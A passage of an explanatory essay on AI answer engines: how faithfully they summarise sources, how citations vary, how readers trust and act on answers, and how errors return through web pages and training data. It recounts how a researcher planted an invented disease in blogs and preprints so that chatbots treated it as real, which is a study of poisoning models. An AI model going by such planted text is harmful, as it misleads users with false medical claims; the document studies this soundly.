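A checker looks for what its instructions describe. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) proposes criteria that come close to a test for inversion, requiring an answer to preserve the evidence's polarity, subjects, conditions, quantities, outcomes and certainty. "Use a weedkiller in spring" would fail for leaving out a condition, even though the page contains that sentence. A final answer that contradicts a correct intermediate statement also fails, which is sensible because many readers look only at the final answer.

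*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) applies finer labels to clinical claims that come with word-for-word quotes. "Strength inflation" covers a claim that turns "may consider" into "should", and "scope inflation" covers one that extends advice for a subgroup to everyone. The second label applies only if the quote itself names the subgroup. Like a featured snippet, a quote can leave out a limit stated in the next sentence of the page, and the checker then can't detect that the claim dropped it.

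*Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) deals with a different omission, such as recommending a product on the word of a paid affiliate without mentioning the payment. Under its test, an answer has a harmful omission if the source has a relevant relationship, the answer adopts the source's claim, the relationship affects how to interpret that claim, and the answer doesn't disclose the relationship. If any of these four conditions is unknown, the result stays unresolved.

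The same formula could detect a lost warning if I recorded whether the page gives one. The page warns against using the weedkiller on new grass, but the answer recommends it and leaves out the warning. For someone with new grass, the warning matters, so the result is 1. For someone with an old lawn, it doesn't, so M and the result are both 0. These results match the earlier definition of a lost condition.

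Zhou and colleagues ran their software on all 81 combinations of yes, no and unknown, and it gave the intended result every time. But they supplied the values themselves, so the test confirms only that the program follows its rule. They leave the hard part, recognizing a relevant warning in ordinary web text, to future work.

### Good sources and faithful answers

An answer should represent its source faithfully, and the source should be suitable for the question. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) scores faithfulness and source quality separately, from 1 to 5. One answer attributed a made-up claim to an authoritative source and scored 1 for faithfulness and 5 for source quality. Another accurately reported an unsuitable source and scored 5 for faithfulness and 1 for source quality. A citation can also be both unfaithful and poorly sourced, as when Perplexity cited a probiotic seller's blog as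 medical evidence about swimming in dirty water.

Google's choice of sources looks good on average. Xu and colleagues used credibility scores from 0 to 1, on which Reuters gets 1.0 and Facebook about 0.41. Sites cited in Overviews averaged 0.73, while links on the first page of results averaged 0.61. Only 14% of Overview citations were to social media and similar sites, compared with half of the first-page links. But the first link alone averaged 0.78, slightly higher than the Overview's sources for the same queries, so someone who usually clicks the top result won't get more credible sources from the Overview. About 40% of the cited pages had no score, and the scores don't show who wrote a page. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used a detection tool that classed about 16% of the sources cited by four engines as AI-generated.

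Xu and colleagues conclude that source quality and faithfulness are "largely independent". If so, Google's Overviews would misreport their sources about as often as they do now even if they cited only excellent pages. This is plausible because the steps that drop a heading or a condition work the same way on good and bad pages.

However, the paper gives no correlation between the two, and its topic averages suggest the opposite. The five topics with the most consistent claims (health, politics, science, business and finance, and hobbies and leisure) are all among the six with the most credible sources. Technology and shopping scored lower on both measures. The subject may explain this pattern, because product pages change often and credibility scores cover mainly news sites. A fair test would compare more and less credible sources within one topic. Without such a test, the safer conclusion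 is that a reputable link doesn't guarantee a faithful summary, since about one in 19 health claims still lacked consistent support.

### Citations change from one run to the next

These audits describe particular answers, and the next person to ask the same question may get different links. Researchers often measure the overlap between two answers' sources with the Jaccard index, which is the number of sources that appear in both answers divided by the number that appear in at least one. If two answers each cite six sources and share four, they cite eight different sources in total, so the index is 4/8, or 0.5.

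In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) submitted the same shopping and health product queries to three engines on nine consecutive days. The median overlap in cited sites was 0.50 for Perplexity, 0.33 to 0.40 for OpenAI's SearchGPT and about 0.30 for Gemini. Citations also differed between batches sent ten minutes apart, too soon for many of the pages to have changed.

Cited pages overlap less than cited sites do. Xu and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.157 in cited pages when a query returned an AI Overview on two different dates, and only 0.24% of these pairs of Overviews cited exactly the same pages. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) reports a median overlap of just over 0.01 for a system that received one prompt ten times. The system's reports drew on many sources, so two runs could cover the same subject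 and cite almost no page in common.

Much of the variation begins in retrieval, before the model writes anything. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) found that the pages ChatGPT retrieved over 20 runs of a query had a low overlap, about 0.3, often because ChatGPT retrieved different pages from the same sites. Citations also change over time. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) compared which of a website's pages were cited in two-week periods ten weeks apart. The periods shared 29% of the variation for Gemini, 14% for ChatGPT and none for Perplexity.

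Figures from different studies aren't directly comparable. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) points out that pooling several runs makes citations look more stable. A source with a 30% chance of appearing in one run has an 83% chance of appearing at least once in five (1 − 0.7^5). Some studies also report the share of the first answer's sources that reappear in the second. In the example with an index of 0.5, that share would be 67%.

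ChatGPT can give similar answers while citing different sites. *Ask Again* (2026) compared the ranked lists it gave to the same question, using a similarity score that reaches 1 for identical lists. When ChatGPT had run the same search, the average score was 0.819 if it cited the same sites and 0.774 if the cited sites differed. The lists may have stayed similar because many pages agree, or because the model relied on its memory and found links to match. A reader who repeats a question and gets the same answer with new links can't tell which happened.

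## What readers believe after a confident answer

A wrong answer does more harm if the reader believes it firmly and looks no further. In the hard drive example, an engine with a 3% error rate was worse than having no engine only because the technicians treated every "yes" as certain.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident an answer is and how often such answers are right. Suppose two engines each give 300 answers and attach a percentage to every one:

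| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers, calibrated engine | Right answers, overconfident engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 55 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 65 |
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 75 |

The overconfident engine's percentages are still somewhat informative, because its 95% answers are right more often than its 60% answers. A reader with this table could treat "95%" as 75%, but people who use an answer engine don't normally have such a table.

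An engine can be perfectly calibrated and still give readers no help in spotting its errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The number is accurate, but it is the same for right and wrong answers. The model lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for guesswork and 100% for perfect separation. In the research the paper reviews, language models mostly reached 70% to 85% on realistic factual questions.

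That leaves a lot of overlap. In one of their simulations, a well-calibrated model scores 71% on this measure and gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5% by declining to answer when its confidence is low, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. Developers are often unwilling to lose that many right answers, so the model answers anyway and readers see the errors too. These figures are for models without web search, so they may not hold for answer engines.

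### From the model's confidence to the reader's

The probability a model assigns to its answer, the confidence its wording conveys and the confidence a reader ends up with can all differ. DeepTRACE's overconfidence scores, for example, measured only the confidence of the wording.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the probability a model gave its answer with readers' confidence in that answer. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probability the model gave to each of the letters A to D. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and took the probability of "true". Readers saw only the question and the model's explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. In an invented example, the model gives its answer a probability of 46% and a reader estimates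 95%.

The experiments had 301 participants in the United States. The 122 who read the models' ordinary explanations tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. The other 179 read explanations that varied in length and in how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer, people judged accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

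The overestimation may be smaller with a current answer engine. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so the three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, were right only 50% to 63% of the time. A reader who assumes 90% accuracy would be badly overconfident in that experiment, but about right for the AI Overviews in the Oumi study. The finding about length is more worrying for answer engines, since a longer explanation can make a reversed claim more convincing without adding evidence.

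Yona and colleagues want a model's wording to reflect its internal uncertainty, so that "I am confident" would mean the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. This would help with errors that appear in some runs but not others, but not with errors a model makes every time. For example, if "restart the server" was listed under the heading "never" and the heading has been lost, a model may read the phrase as a clear instruction and repeat it with complete confidence. Yona and colleagues call such confident errors "honest mistakes" and think only better knowledge can reduce them.

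Readers can't rely on style to judge whether an answer is correct. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, showed research abstracts to 69 people with a background in machine learning or a related field, most of whom held or were pursuing a doctorate. The participants couldn't reliably tell which abstracts a language model had written or edited, although they were confident in their guesses. Recognizing an author is different from recognizing an error, but the result suggests that even specialists learn little from how a text sounds.

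### Whether citations raise trust

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports the largest experiment on citations. Li and Aral showed 4,927 people in the United States answers to nine searches on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The text came from Google's AI Overviews. Some participants saw it with references, some saw it without, and others saw the same text presented as an ordinary search result. Participants rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and Li and Aral measured trust as the average rating, on a scale from 1 to 7.

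On a seven-point scale, people trusted the text 0.04 points more when it was presented as an ordinary search result than as an AI answer, although that difference didn't hold in one of the statistical checks. They were also 0.14 points more willing to share the search-result version with a friend. Adding references to the AI answer raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share by 0.12. These effects are all small.

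For seven of the nine answers, Li and Aral also made a version in which one reference was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust was only 0.02 points lower for these versions, a difference that could be due to chance. They conclude that references raise trust even when they are invalid.

The evidence for this is much better for broken links than for irrelevant ones. Across all seven answers, the margin of error was about 0.03 points, so a bad reference probably reduced the trust that references add by no more than about half. Only two answers had an irrelevant link, and their margin of error was about 0.13 points, which is larger than the entire increase in trust from having references. The text and the other links in each answer were unchanged, so the experiment shows that people overlook one bad link among several. It does not show that a link makes them believe a false statement.

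The other two answers are more revealing because Google's originals already contained errors. For a search about government policies to fight inflation, the Overview included higher government spending and lower tax rates, which are policies for fighting deflation. It cited an article titled "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", yet references significantly raised trust in the answer. Participants rated the answer as a whole, so their ratings don't show how many believed the reversed part.

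The other faulty Overview, about vaccines for adults, recommended a booster every ten years for people aged 19 to 26, while the article it cited gave a much wider age range. A 40-year-old who believed the Overview could wrongly conclude that the advice didn't apply to them.

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 participants each asked ChatGPT ten of their own questions in March 2024 and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations that a Google search had found for the answer, and others saw citations chosen at random from other people's questions.

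| Citations in the answer | Average trust |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

One citation raised trust almost as much as five did. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but trust was 0.27 points lower when the citations were random rather than relevant. Random citations would therefore still raise trust by about 0.13 points compared with none.

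That last figure only weakly supports the paper's claim that even random citations increase trust. Ding and colleagues report only one direct comparison between random links and no links. It covers answers whose links people had checked, and it found no significant difference. Their analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

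The two experiments are compatible. Links can put readers off when all their web addresses are on unrelated subjects, but one bad link among several good ones attracts little notice. Neither experiment deliberately tested the case that matters most for reversed claims, a link to a relevant and reputable page that contradicts the answer. Such a link should be harder to spot than a random one, because nothing looks wrong until the reader compares the page with the answer.

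Readers rarely check an answer's citations. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants could see a link's address by moving the mouse over its number. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had links, or 9.8%. About 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one. Those who checked trusted the answers less, but this doesn't show that checking reduces trust, because people may check when they already have doubts.

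### Visits to other websites

People may also check a claim by opening an ordinary search result. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a field experiment on how AI Overviews affect visits to these results. In January and February 2026, 1,065 people in the United States installed a Chrome extension and used Google as usual for two weeks. The extension hid AI Overviews from a randomly chosen group and moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of the people in that group and the comparison group noticed no change or weren't sure.

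| Searches that triggered an AI Overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search, excluding ads | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

Overviews therefore reduced clicks to other sites by 38%. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the drop is 39.8% in the paper's June 2026 revision. The two groups behaved alike for searches that didn't trigger an Overview, which is strong evidence that the Overviews caused the difference. The effect came almost entirely from Overviews at the top of the page, where clicks fell from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. Overviews lower down made no difference, although Google may place them there for different kinds of searches.

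A third group had to use AI Mode for all its searches and clicked even less, making 0.36 visits per search compared with 0.52 for ordinary Google with Overviews. But many people dropped out of that group or bypassed the extension, so Agarwal and Sen treat the result as exploratory.

A drop in clicks doesn't show that people are worse informed. Someone who wants to know a film's release year and reads it in the Overview has no reason to open a page. Search engineers call this good abandonment. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a ranking change that increased clicks while the predicted rate of good abandonment fell. Even without an Overview, people ended 54% of these searches without visiting another site.

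However, the two groups were equally satisfied with Google and gave it the same ratings for the quality of information and how easy it was to find. If Overviews save people time, it didn't show up in those ratings. The survey didn't test whether anyone had found the right answer, and a person who reads a reversed answer may be satisfied with it until they act on it.

Records of ordinary browsing fit the experiment. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), using 2025 data, reports that people clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. This comparison can't show that Overviews reduce clicks, because the pages with Overviews answer different questions from the pages without them. People very rarely clicked the sources cited in the Overview, which suggests that few readers would discover that a cited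 page contradicts it.

### Attitudes after reading one summary

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested whether AI summaries change what people think. They showed 2,004 participants mock search pages on four publicly debated health issues. The pages had no AI summary, one that emphasized benefits, or one that emphasized harms. Summaries appeared at the top or in the middle of the page.

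The table gives the change compared with no summary, in standard deviations. One standard deviation is a typical distance between a person's rating and the average.

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to act | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for a policy | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.25 means the average reader of a benefits summary was more favorable than about 60% of the people who saw no summary. The effect is modest, but it came from a single short text on a page full of other results.

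The summary of harms clearly changed intentions and policy support, but the summary of benefits had no clear effect on either. The difference between the two effects could have been due to chance, so this doesn't establish that warnings are more persuasive. The summary's position had a smaller effect. Moving it to the top strengthened the shift in attitudes, though the difference was clear only for summaries of harms.

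Summaries of benefits were more persuasive to people who knew less about the issue and to people who trusted AI more. If the same holds for technical questions, a reversed answer would most influence the readers who are least able to recognize it.

People who read about benefits moved 0.25 standard deviations in one direction and people who read about harms moved 0.27 in the other, so the two groups ended up about half a standard deviation apart. If a reversed technical answer works the same way, its reader ends up further from the truth than someone who saw no summary.

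Readers who move toward a summary's view aren't necessarily making a mistake, since people should change their minds when they learn something relevant. The experiment measured persuasion rather than error, and it covered contested subjects on which many people already have opinions. Someone who doesn't know whether a drive is hot-swappable might accept an answer more readily, but they might also be less sure of it and drop it as soon as they open the manual.

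### Decisions and learning compared with ordinary search

A fairer test of an answer engine compares its users with people who search for themselves. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Sofia Spatharioti, David Rothschild and colleagues had people research and compare products using either a traditional search engine or a search tool built on a language model. Those using the language model finished faster. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the tool's information was reliable, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong.

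The tool saved people time on most tasks and gave them little reason to doubt it on the ones where it failed. This pattern makes inverted claims dangerous. The language model in that experiment is now very old, and a newer one should fail less often, but people may also become less watchful as errors become rarer.

Li and Aral object that experiments of this kind compare two systems that give people different information, so they can't separate the effect of format from that of content. Their own experiment avoids this by using the same text in every group, but it measures only trust, so it can't show which format leads to better decisions.

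For their 2025 paper *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning*, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun asked people to learn about practical subjects, such as planting a vegetable garden, and then write advice for someone else. People who had learned from a language model's synthesis wrote shorter and more generic advice than those who had followed web links. Generic advice tends to leave out conditions, so a reader may omit an exception that the engine's answer included.

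Summaries can also help people learn. Xu, Dash and colleagues cite earlier research in which people remembered information better from summaries than from full texts. The findings don't necessarily conflict, since a summary can help readers remember the main point while teaching them less about the details. Both effects are a concern when a summary reverses a claim, because readers may remember the wrong main point and miss the details that might have exposed the error.

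### When the answer corrects the reader

Chatbot answers can also correct errors that readers already believe. In NPR's test of foreign propaganda, most of the chatbots' answers debunked the false story, so a reader who already believed it would usually have seen a correction.

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested whether such corrections work in their 2024 paper *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop persisted two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of the model's claims and judged nearly all of them true.

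That experiment is stronger evidence than most on this subject because it measured belief directly and measured it again later. But the model was instructed to change people's minds and replied to each person's own reasons. Readers look at an AI Overview for only a few seconds, and it is written without information about what they believe, so we can't assume it has the same effect.

Whether an answer engine improves beliefs overall depends on how much its readers already know. Suppose 1,000 people have a view on a yes-no question, and the engine reverses its answer for a random 5% of them. Suppose also that half of the people whose view conflicts with the answer they get change their minds.

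| Readers who are right at first | Corrected | Misled | Readers who are right afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 190 | 15 | 775 |
| 960 | 19 | 24 | 955 |

In the first group, 400 people start out wrong. The engine shows 380 of them the right answer, and half of those, 190 people, accept it. It shows a reversed answer to only 30 of the people who were right, and 15 believe it. In the second group, few people start out wrong, so the engine misleads slightly more people than it corrects. The two effects are equal when readers are already right as often as the engine, however easily they change their minds.

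A specialist should therefore be slower than a beginner to give up a well-founded belief. The same engine can improve the general public's beliefs and mislead experts on questions they had right, so its average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a particular reader should defer to it.

### Whether false beliefs last

These experiments give good evidence that AI summaries reduce visits to other sites and can immediately shift attitudes, and that references raise trust a little. They don't establish that answers reversing a technical claim leave people with lasting false beliefs. Li and Aral asked how trustworthy an answer seemed, Agarwal and Sen recorded clicks, and Xu, Dash and colleagues studied contested health issues. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's audit of AI Overviews also leaves open whether readers come to believe the errors.

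The conspiracy experiment shows that a conversation with a language model can change a belief for months, so lasting effects are plausible. But the experiment changed beliefs toward the truth, with mostly accurate evidence. A false technical belief may not last as long, because people can discover the error when they act on it. Someone who thinks that binary search works on an unsorted list may find out that it doesn't the first time it misses an item.

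Other reversed claims produce no such signal. A patient wrongly told to avoid fat may blame the illness for the resulting weight loss, and a programmer wrongly told that a function is thread-safe may call it from two threads and see no fault for months. An experiment could measure how long such beliefs last by giving some people a correct technical answer and others its reverse, both with the same link, and testing them again several weeks later.

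## How errors return through web pages and training data

An answer engine's error can persist if someone publishes it. Suppose a blogger copies a false statement that a drive is hot-swappable. A search system may retrieve the blog post for the next person who asks about the drive, or a developer may include the post in a future model's training data.

### Two routes back into answers

Errors return faster through retrieval than through training, because a search engine can index a new page within days and an answer engine can then use it. *Technohybridism* (2026) points out that people can spread machine-written language, with real consequences, without anyone retraining a model.

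Training takes much longer, because a developer has to collect the text, train a model on it and release it. The blog post might have no effect for a year. After that, the model could repeat the error without retrieving or linking to the post.

| | Through retrieval | Through training data |
|---|---|---|
| When a wrong page takes effect | After a search system indexes it, often within days | After the release of a model trained on it, months or years later |
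| Who can correct the error | The page's author, other publishers or the engine's operator | Mainly the model's developer |
| How they can correct it | Edit or remove the page, publish a better one, or rank it lower | Remove the text before the next training run, or train the model further |
| What may remain | Copies on other sites | The error in models already in use |

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested whether publishing a correction changes chatbots' answers. From February 2026, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about false claims just before publishing a fact check, and again afterward. In the first five months they listed 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Every model that had accepted a fake photo of a Ryanair cabin window as real got it right once the fact check was online. In other cases, Grok and one Gemini model cited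 the fact checks in their corrected answers, which suggests that retrieval led to the corrections.

Five of the six later errors were repeats. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro continued to describe real footage of a market fire as AI-generated. The sixth was new. Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said he was not the mayor.

Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and reported that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect the ordinary ChatGPT product. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so we can't calculate an error rate from its results. They show that a correction can reach some answers within days and can fail to reach others.

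### A scanning error that models learned

Scanning electron microscopy, a standard laboratory technique, forms an image by sweeping a beam of electrons across a sample. "Vegetative electron microscopy" doesn't exist, but *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) reports that the phrase had appeared in 22 papers on Google Scholar by April 2025.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" probably has two independent origins. In the 1950s, the journal Bacteriological Reviews printed two papers in a two-column layout. Software that later converted the pages to text read across the columns, joining "vegetative" to "electron microscopy". In 2017 and 2019, two Iranian papers used the phrase in English captions and abstracts. This was probably a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

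More papers with the phrase appeared in the 2020s. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that a Russian chemist spotted it in 2022 and told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud. Magazinov found more examples and suggested that a language model had learned the phrase from the bad scan and reproduced it in machine-written text, which other papers then copied.

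Snoswell and colleagues tested the first part of this theory. They gave several models excerpts from the 1950s papers and checked which words the models predicted next. A model that had learned from the bad scan would be likely to continue with the nonsense phrase. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, did so consistently, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced the phrase. In a test of GPT-3.5, the phrase accounted for all 17 of the most likely completions.

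The researchers then compared what developers had disclosed about each model's training data and identified Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages, as the most likely source. According to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, they could identify it only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its GPT-3 paper.

These tests are good evidence that models learned the phrase from text, but weaker evidence of which text they learned it from. GPT-3 is more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, and larger models memorize more, so GPT-2 might have failed to reproduce the phrase even if it had seen it. Because the excerpts came from the papers with the scanning error, the results also don't show how often a model would use the phrase when helping a chemist describe an experiment.

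The second part of Magazinov's theory, that models put the phrase into new papers, is still unproven. The papers from 2017 and 2019 are older than GPT-3, and most of the papers he found had authors from Iran. Translation errors and copying between papers could explain many of the later cases. So Freethink overstates the evidence when it says the researchers "seemingly" proved the theory right.

Springer Nature retracted one of the papers, and MDPI changed the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy" in another. Elsevier first defended the wording as short for electron microscopy of "vegetative structures", although the sample was bacterial cellulose, but later issued a correction. None of this changes a model that has already learned the phrase. A developer could remove every page containing it before training the next model, but Snoswell and colleagues note that this would also remove the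 articles that explain the mistake.

### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania to show students how information gets into language models. The disease supposedly discolors the eyelids of people exposed to blue light from screens. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she describes planting the word in blogs and preprints (papers posted online before peer review). She also made up a researcher and a university because she expected academic sources to carry more weight.

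| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | A blog post introduces bixonimania |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT treat it as real; the first preprint appears late in the month |
| May 6, 2024 | The second preprint appears |
| November 27, 2024 | A paper in the medical journal Cureus cites the second preprint |
| March 2026 | ChatGPT calls the disease probably made up, then treats it as real again; Cureus retracts the paper |
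| April 2026 | Nature reports on the experiment, and the server withdraws the second preprint |

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* quotes answers from April 2024 in which Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Some questions named the disease, while others asked only about eyelid discoloration from blue light.

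The short delay suggests that the chatbots found the disease through web search, since there was little time to train a model on the previous month's blog post and release it. Later answers could have come from web search or training data. Asking the same models with web search turned off would help show which, but no published account describes such a test.

When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They brought up bixonimania, the invented disease, only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen.

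The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), lists the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep as its authors. It describes recruiting "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in "advanced trickery". Its "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometers, which are green to red. But the abstract reads much like an ordinary trial's, apart from those wavelengths and a mention of skin types Q and Z, which don't exist on a scale that runs from I to VI. An engine that retrieved only the abstract would miss the plainest warnings, just as it can miss the heading above a list.

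The Cureus paper, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), studied 250 patients with dark skin around their eyes. In one sentence, it called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cited the preprint. The journal's retraction notice mentioned three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, according to Tangermann (*Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*).

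It is unclear how the reference got into the paper. Osmanovic Thunström told SEE Check, a fact-checking network, that the researchers "probably" asked an AI tool for rare conditions and didn't read the paper it suggested. This is a guess, although SEE Check presents it as established, and the researchers could have found the preprint through an ordinary search. The case shows a false claim moving from the web into chatbots and a journal, but it doesn't prove that a chatbot's answer led to the journal article. Osmanovic Thunström also thinks the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, but she gives no measurements from before and after the citation.

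ChatGPT is the only system that Tangermann reports as giving a sceptical answer about bixonimania before Nature published its article. In March 2026 it replied to Nature that bixonimania was probably "a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later it described the disease as real. Several chatbots gave corrected answers after the article appeared, when a search could also find pages explaining the hoax.

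### Why reversals are harder to trace

Invented terms such as "vegetative electron microscopy" and "bixonimania" are easy to trace, because almost every page that contains one either repeats the mistake or discusses it. The Problematic Paper Screener, a program that checks 130 million articles a week for telltale phrases, now looks for "vegetative electron microscopy". It couldn't find a missing "not" this way, because a reversed sentence consists of ordinary words.

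The completion test has the same limitation. If a model continues "salt" with "raises the freezing point", the error may have come from a page in its training data or from the model itself. Reversed claims could be circulating between answers and web pages without leaving the kind of evidence that exposed these two terms.

However, a reversal of a well-known fact faces more correct pages. In early 2024, no pages explained that bixonimania was fake, whereas a page stating that salt raises the freezing point of water has to compete with many correct ones. Reversals probably spread most easily on obscure technical questions, where one mistaken page may be among the few that a search returns.

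### How many cited pages are AI-written

The error in the hot-swappable drive answer can return only if an engine uses a page that repeats it. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Mowafak Allaham and Nicholas Diakopoulos measured part of this process by checking whether engines cite AI-written pages. They put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, which cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 pages, and they ran it through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram labeled 3,056 of these pages, about 16%, as likely or highly likely to be AI-written.

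The reported share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The ChatGPT figure is probably too low, because it matches 765 labeled pages divided by all 10,453 pages ChatGPT cited, including those whose text the researchers couldn't extract. If they extracted text from 73% of ChatGPT's pages, as they did for the whole sample, its share would be about 10%.

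Allaham and Diakopoulos also tested the detector. It made no mistakes on 200 human texts from before 2022 or on 200 texts they generated with recent models. But it missed about 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written text. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, and never flagged a human-written one, the true share would be about 23%. That estimate depends on all 105 articles being AI-written, which the researchers couldn't confirm.

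The detector can't distinguish a page that AI wrote from one that a person wrote and AI edited. A labeled page may also be accurate, and its text may not have come from an answer engine. The audit's closest example of a loop is factually.co, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool". Twenty-eight of the labeled pages came from this site, so answer engines were citing text that another AI research tool had produced.

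### When models train on model-written text

AI-written pages may also make future models worse in general. In a 2024 paper in Nature, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that training models indiscriminately on the output of earlier models makes rare content disappear. They called this model collapse.

Suppose 1% of the sentences about a battery pack mention an exception for the sealed version. If a model reproduces this rate perfectly and writes 100 sentences about the pack, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none of them mention the exception. In that case, a next model trained only on those sentences can't learn that the exception exists.

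In an earlier, 2023 version of the work, Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model on its own output. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that its performance on real text got worse at first but then leveled off, with an error measure 12.5% to 50% above the original model's. Later generations also produced text that the original model would never have produced.

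The main reply to these findings is that developers can keep their human-written data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that models collapsed when synthetic (model-generated) data replaced the real data, but not when synthetic data accumulated alongside it.

A simple case shows why this helps. Suppose each generation estimates an average from some measurements, produces the same number of artificial measurements around its estimate, and passes them on. If the next generation uses only the artificial ones, every step adds a new random error of the same typical size. After ten generations, the average squared error is ten times that of the first estimate. If each generation instead uses all the data so far, the new error at generation k counts for only 1/k as much. The average squared error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k² times the first. That is 1.55 after ten generations and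 never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its name from this limit.

The limit applies to random errors, which partly cancel out. If each generation's artificial data were off by the same amount in the same direction, the estimate after k generations would have drifted by 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k times that amount. After ten generations the drift would be about 1.9 times that amount, and it would keep growing, though more and more slowly. A tendency to leave out conditions errs in a consistent direction, so keeping the old data would slow its spread but not stop it.

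Researchers also disagree about how far the reassuring result extends. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) found that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) showed that accumulating data can prevent collapse in well-behaved models, but some models collapse severely anyway. In a small experiment, *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) retrained GPT-2 over seven generations. The damage kept growing when all the training text was synthetic, but nearly leveled off when some of it was real.

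Part of the dispute is about definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight meanings of "model collapse" in 28 papers. If an error grows to 1.64 times its original size and then levels off, it counts as collapse when the term means any increase, but not when it means unlimited increase. They conclude that developers can readily avoid several of the most catastrophic scenarios, partly because these assume that developers delete all their old data. But they consider the loss of rare content a real threat, and they warn that training on made-up facts could be especially harmful for search companies.

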